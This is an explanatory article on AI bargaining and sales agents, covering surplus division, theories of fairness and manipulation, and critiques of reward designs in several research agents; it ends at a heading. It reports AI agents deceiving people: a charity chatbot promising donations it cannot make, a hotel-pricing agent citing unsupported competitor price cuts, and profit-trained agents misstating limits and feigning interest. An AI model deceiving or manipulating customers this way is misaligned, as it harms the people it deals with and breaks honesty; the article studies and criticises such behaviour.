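# AI Agents That Bargain with Customers: Fair Deals, Persuasion and Safeguards

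## How a price bargain divides value, and what counts as fair or manipulative

An AI bargaining agent is a program that negotiates a deal, usually over price, by exchanging offers and messages with another party. Most such agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The business that deploys the agent writes its instructions and sets its limits, and the agent acts for that business as a salesperson would. The customer may be a person typing into a chat window or may use their own agent. Large companies also use such programs when they buy. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites Walmart, whose automated negotiation systems conclude binding procurement contracts.

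A seller's agent serves the seller even when it is polite to the customer. According to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the agent has to stay above a private cost limit, look for signs in the buyer's messages of how much the buyer would pay, and bring the talks to a close. A seller that deals with many buyers at once, through separate channels, must also find the buyer who privately values the item most. A customer who mentions a budget in passing, as people do with a helpful shop assistant, has revealed it to the seller's side.

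### The bargaining range and the surplus

Suppose a shop lists a laptop at $1,000. The shop would accept as little as $600, because below that it does better to return the laptop to its supplier. The customer would pay up to $900, because a rival shop sells the same model at that price. Economists call these limits reservation prices, the worst prices each party would accept. Both parties gain from a deal at any price between the limits, so the bargaining range runs from $600 to $900 and excludes the list price.

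The $300 between the limits is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. Changing the price within this range changes how the two parties split the surplus, but not its size. At a price *p* the customer gains 900 − *p* and the shop gains *p* − 600, so the customer's share of the surplus is (900 − *p*) / 300.

| Price | Customer's gain | Shop's gain | Customer's surplus share | Product of the two gains |
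|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $200 | $100 | two thirds | 20,000 |
| $750 | $150 | $150 | half | 22,500 |
| $850 | $50 | $250 | one sixth | 12,500 |

The customer, who does not know the shop's minimum, cannot draw up this table. At $850 the customer sees 15% off the list price.

The list price itself is partly responsible for this. It can act as an anchor, an opening figure that pulls later offers towards it, even though nobody in the example would pay $1,000. If the customer answers with $700 and the two sides split the difference, they settle on $850. If the customer had offered $500 instead, splitting the difference would have produced $750. The midpoint between two offers can be far from the midpoint between the two sides' limits.

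Surplus share describes only the deals that happen. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining with models on both sides, reports the buyer's share over agreed deals alone and counts failed deals as zero in a separate measure of efficiency. Failed deals matter because a seller can get a larger share of each deal and still earn less overall. A shop's agent that holds out for $850 and loses half its customers earns $125 per conversation on average, while one that settles at $750 every time earns $150. The share can also change with the margin, even for the same model. When the researchers tripled the margin between cost and retail price, the buyers' average share rose from 39.9% to 52.7%.

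### Four meanings of fairness

People who call a price fair may mean that it divides the surplus evenly, that the parties reached it properly, that it seems fair to those involved, or that similar customers get similar terms.

Even division has the most mathematics behind it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational bargainers should expect to get, and laid down conditions for the answer. No other available deal may leave both of them better off. If their situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. If they would choose some deal from a wide set of options, they must still choose it when other options disappear. The answer also may not depend on the scale that measures each person's satisfaction. Only one rule meets all of these conditions, and it is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two gains. For the laptop this means choosing *p* to maximise

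(900 − *p*) × (*p* − 600),

which gives $750, as the last column of the table suggests. Where money measures both gains there is a shortcut. Any way of dividing the $300 is as available to one party as to the other, so the situation is symmetrical, and the parties must take $150 each.

The Nash bargaining solution does not always split the money evenly, though. Suppose the customer is short of money, so the first dollars saved matter far more than later ones, and satisfaction grows with the square root of the saving. The Nash product then peaks at a price of $800, which gives the customer only a third of the surplus. This is believable as a forecast, because a party who badly needs a small gain gives way sooner, but it looks perverse as a standard of fairness.

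An even split of the surplus can produce a price that seems unfair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) shows with the case of a hiker lost in the desert. A passer-by charges the hiker $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus, and an even split would put the price near $500,000. The rule also accepts each side's limit as given, even when misfortune has lowered it. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a burglary on holiday leaves a traveller with nothing to sell but a phone, which might fetch $1,000 with more time. The only available buyer will pay at most $200 and the traveller would accept $100, so the Nash price is $150. Few philosophers now base an account of exploitation on equal shares. The even split is still a usable benchmark for ordinary goods, such as a laptop that rival sellers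 nearby also stock, but it is not a complete test of fairness.

Procedural fairness concerns how the parties reached the price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is the one a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, free of unequal information and undue pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation finds this too strict. A seller can fairly charge more for a sandwich to someone who forgot to bring lunch, and a person who spent years acquiring knowledge can fairly charge for it. Whether pressure is unfair depends on its source and degree. The pressure is unfair when the buyer is hungry because a thief took their sandwich, or when a rescuer asks a drowning swimmer for $100,000. Deception is unfair under any of these standards.

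Perceived fairness is how fair a deal seems to those who made it or rate it. The laptop's customer has to judge from what is visible, such as the discount, the tone of the conversation and whether the shop made concessions, and splitting the difference between $1,000 and $700 may feel very fair. A company that surveys its customers after a chat measures only this perception, so warmer wording could raise the score even if the price stayed the same.

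Judging a price by equal treatment means comparing one customer with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a port with ordinary supplies, because everyone in the hungry port faced the same market. But he condemned singling out one buyer. If a ship's anchor normally costs £100, he thought, a merchant may not charge £5,000 to a captain in distress who has no choice but to pay. Personalised pricing, in which a seller uses data about a person to set that person's price, can make such singling out routine.

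The laptop example shows that a deal can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another, so a shop that promises "fair" prices has to say which it means. If the shop's agent invents a rival buyer to get the customer to pay $750, the surplus is divided evenly but the procedure is unfair. If the two haggle honestly and the customer, a poor haggler, settles at $850, the procedure may be fair even though the shop gets five sixths of the surplus. Good behaviour can't remove the conflict between even division and equal treatment. Suppose a second customer would pay at most $700. An even split charges this customer $650 and the first one $750. A single price of $680 treats them alike but gives the first customer 73% of the surplus in their deal and the second only 20%.

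### Whether a voluntary deal can be unfair

A long tradition holds that the way a bargain divides value doesn't determine whether it is fair. Steiner reports in *Exploitation Takes Time* that classical or libertarian liberalism tends to treat voluntary choice as what makes an outcome legitimate, which leaves no room for a voluntary exchange to be exploitative. The argument is a good one in the laptop case. At $850 the customer is $50 better off than at the rival shop. Nobody forced the purchase, the shop has no duty to justify its price by its costs, and a customer who dislikes the price can go to the rival.

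The usual form of this view requires the choice to be informed as well as voluntary, and critics question whether it is informed. Nash derived the even split by assuming two people of equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. A shop's agent and a customer seldom meet those conditions. The shop knows its own minimum price and can test its agent on thousands of conversations, while the customer may buy a laptop once in several years. Still, the sandwich case suggests that inequality alone does little to show that a bargain is unfair, and the better-informed party may not always win.

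In one experiment, the better-informed side of a bargain got less than half of the surplus, although game theory predicts that it will take most of it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain with each other over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only the range from which its opponent's price came. Depending on the model, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the surplus when the seller was the informed side, and the seller took between 62% and 68% when the buyer was. The informed side conceded towards the ambitious anchor of the side that knew less. Both sides were models and a deal always benefited both, so it would be rash to expect a shop's customers to gain from knowing less.

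The part of the critics' reply that seems to hold up is narrower than a demand for equal shares. If a deal is fair because the customer chose it knowing the relevant facts, then an agent that distorts those facts or manipulates the choice removes the only thing that made the deal fair. Libertarians and their critics can agree on this, and it shifts the argument from the price to what the agent said to reach it.

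### Persuasion, bluffing, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. It includes both respectable and disreputable kinds, and four things the shop's agent might write about the laptop help to show the difference.

Suppose a shop truthfully tells a customer, "The shop across the road charges $900 for this model, and I can do $850." The customer can cross the road to check the rival's price. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), calls this rational persuasion. The speaker offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the person should come to endorse the new belief authentically. Persuasion can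 meet these standards even if the shop profits from it. Honesty doesn't require the shop to reveal its $600 minimum, though choosing a true statement to create a false impression would be dishonest.

An agent that tells a customer "I can't go below $850" when it could accept $600 is bluffing, or misstating its own bargaining position. Philosophers have argued over such bluffs for decades. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) describes a house seller who calls $90,000 the lowest acceptable price but would take $80,000. By standard definitions that is a lie, but Carson argues that such bluffing typically is not, because people who negotiate have given up the usual guarantee that statements about their position are true. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, rejects the idea that all negotiators have tacitly agreed to this. If they had, saying so aloud should make no difference, yet talks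 in which both sides announced that they might be lying would lose most of their meaning.

That argument is weaker than it seems. Poker players expect bluffs, but bluffing still works because they don't know which bets are bluffs. Another defence doesn't appeal to consent. It holds that someone who knowingly haggles accepts the risk of hearing a false bottom line and is free to offer one back. But this defence works only for customers who know they are haggling. A used-car buyer knows this, but someone who opens a chat window to ask about battery life may well not, so a shop chatbot's bluff is harder to excuse than a dealer's. Consumer law has its own tests for such statements.

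Suppose the shop's program tells a customer that someone else is coming at five to buy the laptop, when nobody is. This falsehood is about something outside the shop's own position, and a customer who believes it will misjudge how long the laptop will stay on sale. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of deception that applies to software without making claims about its inner life. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other accepts the proposition, the proposition is false, and the first agent does not itself operate as though it were true. The test of what an agent "believes" is whether it behaves differently when the proposition is true and when it is false. If the shop's program keeps offering the laptop to new visitors for pickup at six, it is not operating as though a buyer were due at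 five.

Strictly, a successful bluff is also deception under this definition. It differs from other deception because it concerns the speaker's own limit and the listener may expect it. A true statement can also deceive. "Two people asked about this model today" may be accurate, but it is misleading if both of them bought something else. Sherwood calls this paltering.

Human negotiators are often not candid. In one simulation that Sherwood describes, 96 business students bargained with a supplier over a truck part that they knew would soon be obsolete. When the supplier's representatives asked directly how long the contract would last, 2% of the students told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. The models in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues mostly stopped short of outright lies. Another model scored them on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically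 true statements and 2 meant withholding information. The informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when its counterpart was uninformed. In one exchange, a seller with a minimum of $1.29 proposed $1.95 as a "fair price".

Suppose an AI agent tells a customer, "Your daughter starts college on Monday. Would you really let her down over fifty dollars?" The customer mentioned the daughter earlier, so nothing in the message is false. Most people would still call it manipulative, but it is hard to say why. One influential theory, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that guilt trips and nagging are not hidden at all. Another theory holds that manipulation bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that peer pressure and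 charm do not seem to bypass reason, while innocent influences do, such as taking someone's word for something.

Two other approaches come closer. On the trickery view, the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or guilt out of proportion to its cause. On the pressure view, the manipulator penalizes refusal without going as far as coercion. The message about the daughter does some of both. Joel Rudinow combined the two views in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes, this definition does not explain what its two halves have in common. Robert Noggle has since suggested that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict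 definition will succeed, and treats manipulation as a cluster of features present in different degrees.

For judging a sales agent, it is enough to define manipulation, roughly as Rudinow does, as influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness and not by giving relevant reasons. By this definition, the invented buyer is both manipulation and deception, the message about the daughter is manipulation without deception, and the bluff is a disputed case. The definition also separates the wrong in the method from the damage in the result. Akbulut and colleagues call the first process harm, which occurs whenever someone manipulates, and the second outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A customer pushed by guilt into buying at $750 has suffered process harm, even though they still get half the surplus.

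### Reward functions and reinforcement learning

Whether an agent writes the sentence about the rival shop or the one about the invented buyer depends partly on its instructions and partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out behaviour and repeats what earns more reward, so the reward function, the formula that scores each attempt, determines what it learns to do. Suppose the laptop shop's developers set the reward at the final price minus $600, with zero for no deal. The agent trains over many practice bargains, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model to make the messages in high-scoring conversations more likely. A sale at $750 scores 150 and a sale at $850 scores 250. If the invented buyer at five o'clock made the difference, the lie added 100 points, and the formula subtracts nothing for it. Developers can add terms for honesty or fairness,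 but the agent will learn only as much of either as those terms measure. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models against other models on financial gain alone, the agents became better at bargaining and less honest.

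## The Integrative Negotiation Agent: a sales chatbot rewarded for price and strategy

A developer can also combine money with other goals in one reward. *INA* (Ahmad, Saurabh and colleagues, 2023) does this for the Integrative Negotiation Agent, a research prototype of a chatbot that sells electronics. The team built it at the Indian Institute of Technology Patna with Accenture Labs, the research arm of a consulting company, under an Accenture grant for agents with "Negotiation and Influencing ability". The agent's reward has four parts, two of which depend on the price. The team hoped this reward would lead the agent to deals that benefit both sides.

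Negotiation researchers call a bargain distributive when one party can gain only what the other loses, as when the laptop shop and its customer haggle over price alone. In an integrative bargain, the parties change the deal so that both can gain. The agent sells each product as a bundle with accessories, and the customer can ask to add or drop an item. For example, a customer who already owns a television stand can ask to drop it from the bundle to avoid paying for a second one.

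### Invented customers and a concession formula

CraigslistBargains, the best-known collection of marketplace haggling, covers the price of single products. The team needed conversations about bundles, so it generated them instead of collecting them. A program first plotted each conversation as a sequence of intents, such as greeting, asking for a lower price, removing an item or accepting. The order was largely random, but the customer always opened with a greeting, and after two turns of haggling over price the plot moved on to adding or removing an item.

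A formula set the prices in the plot. If the seller last asked for *S* and the customer last offered *B*, then at turn *t* the two new figures are

seller's new price = *B* + (*S* − *B*) × e^(−*kt*)

customer's new offer = *S* − (*S* − *B*) × e^(−*kt*)

The factor e^(−*kt*) shrinks towards zero as the turns pass, so each side moves towards the other's last figure. The constant *k* controls how fast this happens. The team set *k* to 0.6 for the seller and 0.4 for the customer, assuming that customers stick more closely to their budgets.

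Suppose the laptop shop asks for $1,000 and the customer offers $700. One turn later, the shop asks for $865 and the customer offers $799. After another turn, the shop would take $819 and the customer would pay $835, so they have a deal. If the customer had opened at $500, the same steps would have led to a deal between $698 and $725. Because the formula contains neither side's reservation price, the opening figures largely determine the final price, and the program has to store the seller's minimum separately.

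The team simulated bargains at several concession rates. At the rates it adopted, the customer scored 0.64 and the seller 0.53 on an index of how far the final price beat each side's limit. With the rates swapped, the customer scored 0.51 and the seller 0.65. The invented conversations therefore slightly favour the customer, although the later rewards favour the seller.

The plot also needed a rule for when the seller accepts. A sensible rule is to accept once the customer's offer comes within a small tolerance of the asking price, but the printed inequality is reversed, so the seller would accept only offers below that threshold. This is presumably a mistake, though a later paper from the same group repeats it.

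GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, then turned each plot into sentences. The prompt for each intent contained about four worked examples. When the plot called for the seller to hold its price, the seller was supposed to stress the "value and fairness of the current deal". In one worked example, a customer says they could go up to $570 for a laptop, and the seller answers that the machine is high-end and well worth $770.

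Three human experts corrected the conversations, checking each message against the product database and the plot. They dropped conversations with garbled sentences and removed or rephrased any message in which the agent pretended to be human. The finished dataset has 4,163 conversations of about 13 turns each, none of which involved a real customer.

### From imitation to reward

Ahmad and colleagues trained the agent in two stages. In the first, they trained GPT-2, a language model that was already small and old by 2023, only to imitate the invented seller in the dataset. The model learned to assign a high probability to the seller's next message, given the conversation so far.

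The second stage of training was reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote three candidate replies, the reward function scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm limits how much one update can change the model, which keeps it from learning to write nonsense that happens to score well.

The researchers do not describe any real or simulated customer answering the agent during this stage. If there was none, the agent could not discover by trial and error which tactics make a person pay more. It could only learn to prefer some replies over others within conversations that resembled the dataset. It is therefore easier to establish what behavior the reward encourages than how much it changed this agent.

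The total reward is a weighted sum:

*R* = 0.2 *R*₁ + 0.2 *R*₂ + 0.3 *R*₃ + 0.2 *R*₄

The researchers state that the weights add up to 1, but the actual sum is 0.9. This does not affect the parts' relative weights.

Two parts of the reward concern the conversation. *R*₁, the intent-consistency reward, is the probability that a message carries the intent the agent planned, such as lowering the price or giving information. A separate classifier estimates this probability and identifies the right intent 71.2% of the time. *R*₄, the interactiveness reward, discourages repetition. It equals 1 minus the average similarity in wording between the new message and earlier messages with the same intent.

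The price-gap reward, *R*₂, is the final price divided by the seller's opening price, on the reasoning that a seller wins by conceding as little of that opening price as possible.

*R*₃ is the negotiation-strategy reward. It depends on the customer's offer, the seller's minimum and whether the conversation ends in acceptance or rejection. First take the margin of the offer over the minimum:

*x* = (customer's offer − seller's minimum) / seller's minimum

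If *x* is zero or more, the reward is e^*x* for a conversation that ends in acceptance and −e^*x* for one that ends in rejection. If *x* is negative, the reward is zero in both cases.

### What the price rewards favour

The laptop's opening price is $1,000, and the seller's minimum is $600. The two price rewards below use the agreed price as the customer's offer.

| Agreed price | Customer's surplus share | Price-gap reward | Negotiation-strategy reward | Weighted sum of the two |
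|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | two thirds | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| $750 | half | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| $850 | one sixth | 0.85 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| $900 | nothing | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.67 |

At $700, for example, the sum is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1.18, or about 0.49. The reward rises as the customer's share falls, with no bonus for the even split at $750. Among the deals a well-informed customer would accept, it is highest at $900, where the customer gains nothing.

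The reward does not include the customer's valuation. Suppose a second customer would pay at most $760 for the laptop. At a price of $750, this customer gains $10 and the original customer would have gained $150, but the agent earns the same reward for either sale. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) does include the buyer's budget in its reward for a buyer's agent. One term is the buyer's share of the surplus, (budget − deal price) / (budget − cost), but that reward is just as one-sided, in the buyer's favour.

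The agent's reward still gives it less incentive to push for a high price than a reward based on profit would. Because e^0 is 1, a sale at the minimum price of $600 already earns 0.42, and raising the price to $900 adds only about 0.25, so most of the reward comes from closing a deal at all. Suppose the agent can have $750 for certain or hold out for $850 and risk losing the sale. If a lost sale scores zero, holding out is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 86% of the time. An agent rewarded only for profit would hold out whenever the chance of success exceeded 60%. The penalty for rejection makes this agent even more cautious.

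The formula does not reward the agent for rejecting offers below the seller's minimum, although Ahmad and colleagues write that it does. If a customer offers $550 for the laptop, *x* is negative, and the formula gives zero whether the agent accepts or rejects. The price-gap reward may even favor accepting. The agent receives 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.11, from that term for a sale at $550. The researchers do not define the final price of a failed sale, but if it counts as zero, the agent receives a higher reward for selling at a loss than for refusing. The agent may have learned to respect the minimum by imitating the dataset, but a negative score for accepting a loss would have been a simple fix.

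### Why a reward for the seller raised rated fairness

The human evaluation suggests that the price-gap reward made deals fairer to customers, although this arithmetic would lead one to expect the opposite. Three postgraduate evaluators played the customer, each in 15 conversations with the agent, and scored it on a stated scale of 1 to 3. The researchers also scored versions of the agent they had trained with one reward missing, and an earlier dialogue model, ARDM. Two of the five measures concern the bargain. "Outcome fairness" was the evaluator's judgement of how fair the final outcome was, so it measures perceived fairness rather than the actual division of the surplus. "Bargaining efficacy" was the agent's ability to influence the customer's decision with arguments or incentives.

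| Version | Rated outcome fairness | Rated bargaining efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Without the price-gap reward | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Without the negotiation-strategy reward | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Without the intent-consistency reward | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Without the interactiveness reward | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ARDM | 1.2 | 0 |

The other scores in the fairness column make it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that the price rewards make negotiation fairer. Removing the intent-consistency reward, which has nothing to do with price, lowered rated fairness by exactly as much as removing the price-gap reward did. Removing the repetition penalty lowered it as much as removing the strategy reward did. The evaluators seem to have given lower fairness scores to any agent that talked less well.

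Another possible explanation is that an agent without the price-gap reward gave way too easily or changed its price erratically, which an evaluator thinking of both parties could reasonably call unfair. The agent had also learned to defend a price by talking about its value and fairness, and this may have partly influenced the scores. Comparing the prices that each version reached could separate these explanations, but the paper reports no average price. It also gives no maximum price for the people who played the customers, so readers can't calculate how the surplus was shared.

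A gap of 0.2 across 45 conversations is also small, equivalent to nine scores that differ by one point. A single evaluator who marked one version 0.6 lower on average could produce this gap. The researchers give no margin of error and do not state how many conversations each reduced version had.

Some of the reported averages are also below 1, which is impossible on a scale of 1 to 3. ARDM scored 0 for bargaining efficacy and 0.5 for negotiation consistency, and variants of ARDM scored 0.4 and 0.8 on these measures. The evaluators may have used a scale that began at 0. That would change the meaning of the main result, because a fairness score of 1.8 is below the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 3 but above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 3.

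A later experiment makes it more likely that such ratings reflect an agent's manner. *GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR* (Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues, 2025), from the same Patna group, describes a polite sales agent trained partly on the same electronics conversations. Its rewards cover negotiation strategy, politeness, coherence and engagement, and none depends on price. Human evaluators, this time using a scale of 1 to 5, gave the polite agent 4.45 for outcome fairness and the Integrative Negotiation Agent 2.86. The lowest score, 2.37, went to a system based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Priya and colleagues complain that this system hardly negotiates. It replies "Yes, we can!" when a customer asks for a price of $1,250.

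If that reply is typical, the seller that gave customers what they asked for received the worst fairness rating. The evaluators may have thought the deals were unfair to the seller, or they may have felt that the exchanges lacked the courtesy and give-and-take of a proper negotiation. Either way, a shop can't use the rating to show that its customers get a good share of the surplus.

### When persuasiveness itself earns a reward

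Evaluators rated the Integrative Negotiation Agent's persuasiveness as "bargaining efficacy", but no part of the agent's reward measured it. The ratings weakly suggest that the price-gap reward encouraged persuasion anyway. Removing that reward cut bargaining efficacy from 1.8 to 1.2, at least twice the drop from removing any other reward. This would make sense, since a seller trying to stay near its opening price has to give the customer a reason to pay it.

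Members of the same group had already rewarded persuasion directly. Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, trained a chatbot to ask people for donations to the charity Save the Children. They started from 1,017 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate. A classifier sorted each of the chatbot's messages into one of 11 classes of persuasion strategy, which include appeals to emotion and to the charity's credibility. The reward compared the result with the strategy that the human persuader had used at the same point:

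persuasion reward = *P*(human's strategy) − 2 × *P*(all other strategies)

Here *P* is the probability that the classifier assigns. If it is 90% confident that the message uses the human's strategy, the reward is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.7. At 60% confidence, the reward falls to −0.2. The formula measures resemblance to a human persuader, regardless of whether the other person gave any money or was glad to have done so.

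The persuasion reward had a weight of 0.25, and a similar reward for matching the human's emotion had 0.55. Two further rewards, for consistency and repetition, had 0.1 each. The team chose these weights because they made the model best at predicting text, not because they reflected a judgement about how persuasive a chatbot should be. The combinations it tried differed very little, scoring between 11.25 and 11.32 on a measure where lower is better.

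Twenty people then talked with the chatbot. They agreed to donate 68% of the time, compared with 61% for an earlier chatbot trained without the emotion and persuasion rewards and 50% for one trained by imitation alone. They also rated the new chatbot more persuasive, at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 2.98 and 2.33 for the other two. With only 20 people, the seven-point difference in donations is weak evidence of an improvement. The effects of the two rewards also can't be separated, because the chatbot received both.

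A chatbot that imitates human persuaders can make false promises. In one sample conversation, the chatbot tells a hesitant person that it will give half of its earnings to the charity, and then that it plans to donate two dollars. The person gives 10 cents. Human persuaders in the original conversations could make such a promise truthfully, but a chatbot has no earnings, so its promise is deceptive manipulation. The chatbot trained by imitation alone also offered to donate a dollar, so the persuasion reward was not the sole cause. But a reward for matching the human's strategy gives a false promise the same credit as a true one. Samad and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method of labelling conversations for coercion or manipulation.

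The group's later negotiation agents are mostly rewarded for matching a negotiation strategy. *TRIP NEGOTIATOR* (Priya, Yasheshbhai and colleagues, 2024) presents a travel agent rewarded for suiting its replies to the traveller's tastes and for following a suitable negotiation strategy and phase. Like the polite sales agent, it gets no reward for price. Its handling of price comes from its training conversations, which reused the concession formula but had the agent concede faster to low-budget travellers than to high-budget ones.

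*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), another collaboration between the Patna institute and Accenture, made persuasion an explicit goal again, in a system for selling motor insurance. It combines five rewards, one of which comes from a second language model that scores each reply for persuasiveness, negotiation effectiveness and engagement. The rewards train a component that decides, at each turn, which specialist models to use, such as one that detects the customer's mood and one that proposes a persuasion strategy. The part that writes the reply then learns to use their outputs.

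Human raters gave the largest version 4.54 out of 5 for persuasive effectiveness and 4.45 for "resistance handling", compared with 3.10 and 3.76 for the same model trained only by imitation. The tests used stored conversations, most of them drafted by another language model, and involved no live customers. In a sample reply that the researchers praise, the agent assures a customer who asks about weekend rides that help is "always just a call away". Neither the ratings nor the rewards measure whether the policy suits the customer. Kirti and colleagues describe their system as decision support and reject coercive or repetitive pressure, but the reward includes a separate penalty only for repetition.

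A commercial system provides better evidence that such training can change what people agree to. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that phones hotel managers for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, and asks them to lower their room prices. The main reward comes from a model trained on human preferences between replies. A language-model judge scores persuasive style and emotional tact, among other things, while fixed rules check the numbers and format. These scores and checks can reduce the main reward to zero or double it.

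In a trial with 9,653 real conversations, hotel managers agreed to 25.26% of the agent's price requests, compared with 19.32% for the company's older system. The older system was a different kind of program, so the trial does not isolate the effect of rewarding persuasion. Zeng and colleagues do not measure what the hotels gained or lost from the price cuts.

The agent is instructed not to make things up, and its instructions state that it knows only the target price and the current price. Yet in one reply, which Zeng and colleagues present as a skill that emerged in training, it tells a manager that several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered their prices. The claim may have been true, since the platform seeks cuts where it considers a hotel uncompetitive, but nothing in the instructions gave the agent grounds for it. The training data encouraged such claims. In one pair of example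 replies, the preferred one tells a reluctant manager that nearby hotels are cutting their prices, while the rejected one repeats the request. Because these examples determine the reward, favouring unsupported claims in them weakens the instruction to be honest.

### Whether bundles and the right to refuse make it fair

Ahmad and colleagues defend their agent by arguing that bargaining over bundles benefits both sides because it gives customers more flexibility. They add that a customer who dislikes the deal can reject it at any point.

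The argument about bundles is partly right. Suppose the laptop comes with a mouse that costs the shop $30 but is worth only $10 to the customer. With the mouse, the shop's minimum is $630 and the customer's maximum is $910, so the surplus is $280, compared with $300 without it. If the agent sells the laptop alone for $845 instead of the bundle for $860, both sides are better off: the customer's gain rises from $50 to $55 and the shop's from $230 to $245. An agent that could discuss only the price would have missed this deal.

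But the shop has taken $15 of the extra $20 and still keeps about five sixths of the whole surplus. At $849, the customer would get only $1 of the improvement, and both sides would still have won. The researchers define a good outcome in integrative negotiation as one that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. Once the parties have agreed on what is in the bundle, every price between their limits meets that test, so a laptop sold at $610 and one sold at $890 are equally "win-win".

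The published sample conversation, between the agent and a person playing the customer, contains both kinds of bargaining. They bargain over a television with a stand and an extension cord, at prices that are marked in dollars but look more like rupees. The agent first asks for $66,600. When the customer drops the stand and then the cord, the agent lowers its price by $4,600, which is $1,100 more than the drop in the seller's minimum price. This part of the conversation supports the researchers' case.

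Then the two haggle over the television alone, for which the seller's minimum is $53,500. The customer mentions a budget of $59,500. The agent asks for $61,000 and says $59,000 would be too little, though that is $5,500 above the seller's minimum. They settle on $60,000, $500 above the customer's stated budget. The customer may also have been bluffing, and the record doesn't include their true maximum, so we can't know how the two split the surplus. The agent also tells the customer that the television comes with a remote shutter release, which is a camera accessory.

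The right to refuse gives customers some bargaining power. The dataset includes an intent called "avoid rejection", and in its example the seller agrees to go ahead at a stated price and proposes moving to checkout. But like any defence based on voluntary choice, this one holds only if the agent has not misled the customer.

The reward also gives the agent an incentive to prevent refusal. If the customer's last offer was $700 and the conversation ends in rejection, the negotiation-strategy reward contributes −0.35 to the total, compared with 0.35 if the agent had accepted. This is reasonable up to a point, because a failed deal at that price hurts both parties. But the agent would get a higher reward by inventing another buyer and closing at $850 than by accepting $700, just as it would under a reward for profit alone.

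## Agents trained only on profit or sales

Several research groups have trained agents on the financial result alone, with no reward for politeness, strategy or style. Most practised against a counterparty that responded to them, so they could learn by trial and error what moves a price. They learned to open with extreme offers and hold out, and in the published conversations they also misstate their limits. However, the counterparty was nearly always another language model, and the same tactics might not work on people.

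### Selfish agents and people who walk away

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used a game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. The items are worth up to 10 points to each player, and neither knows what they are worth to the other. A model first learned to imitate human players. It then bargained with a fixed copy of itself, and its reward was the number of points it won. In some conversations, the trained agent asked for an item that was worth nothing to it and later gave that item up as a concession, although nobody had programmed it to deceive.

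The practice partner was too agreeable and tended to accept any offer. About 80% of the human conversations it imitated had ended in a deal. In one example from *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023), it accepts a division worth 0 points to itself and 8 to the trained agent. The researchers rebuilt the agent and tested it and five variants on people, in about 100 conversations each. Three of the six agents had a selfish reward, equal to their own points. The other three had a fair reward, equal to their own points minus three quarters of the gap between the two scores. Under the fair reward, winning 8 to 4 earns 5 (8 − 0.75 × 4), while a 6–6 split earns 6. The researchers also varied the practice partner.

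| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal | Person's satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% | 4.2 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% | 4.0 |

A fifth of the conversations with the standard selfish agent ended without a deal, which cancelled out what it gained in the others. But an agent that had the same selfish reward and had practised on a stubborn partner left people with at least as many points as the fair agent did. It had learned that a failed deal earns nothing. The players valued the items differently, so a clever division could help both, which isn't possible when they haggle over price alone. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's treatment of people depends on its practice partner as well as on its reward.

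### A buyer trained on its share of the surplus

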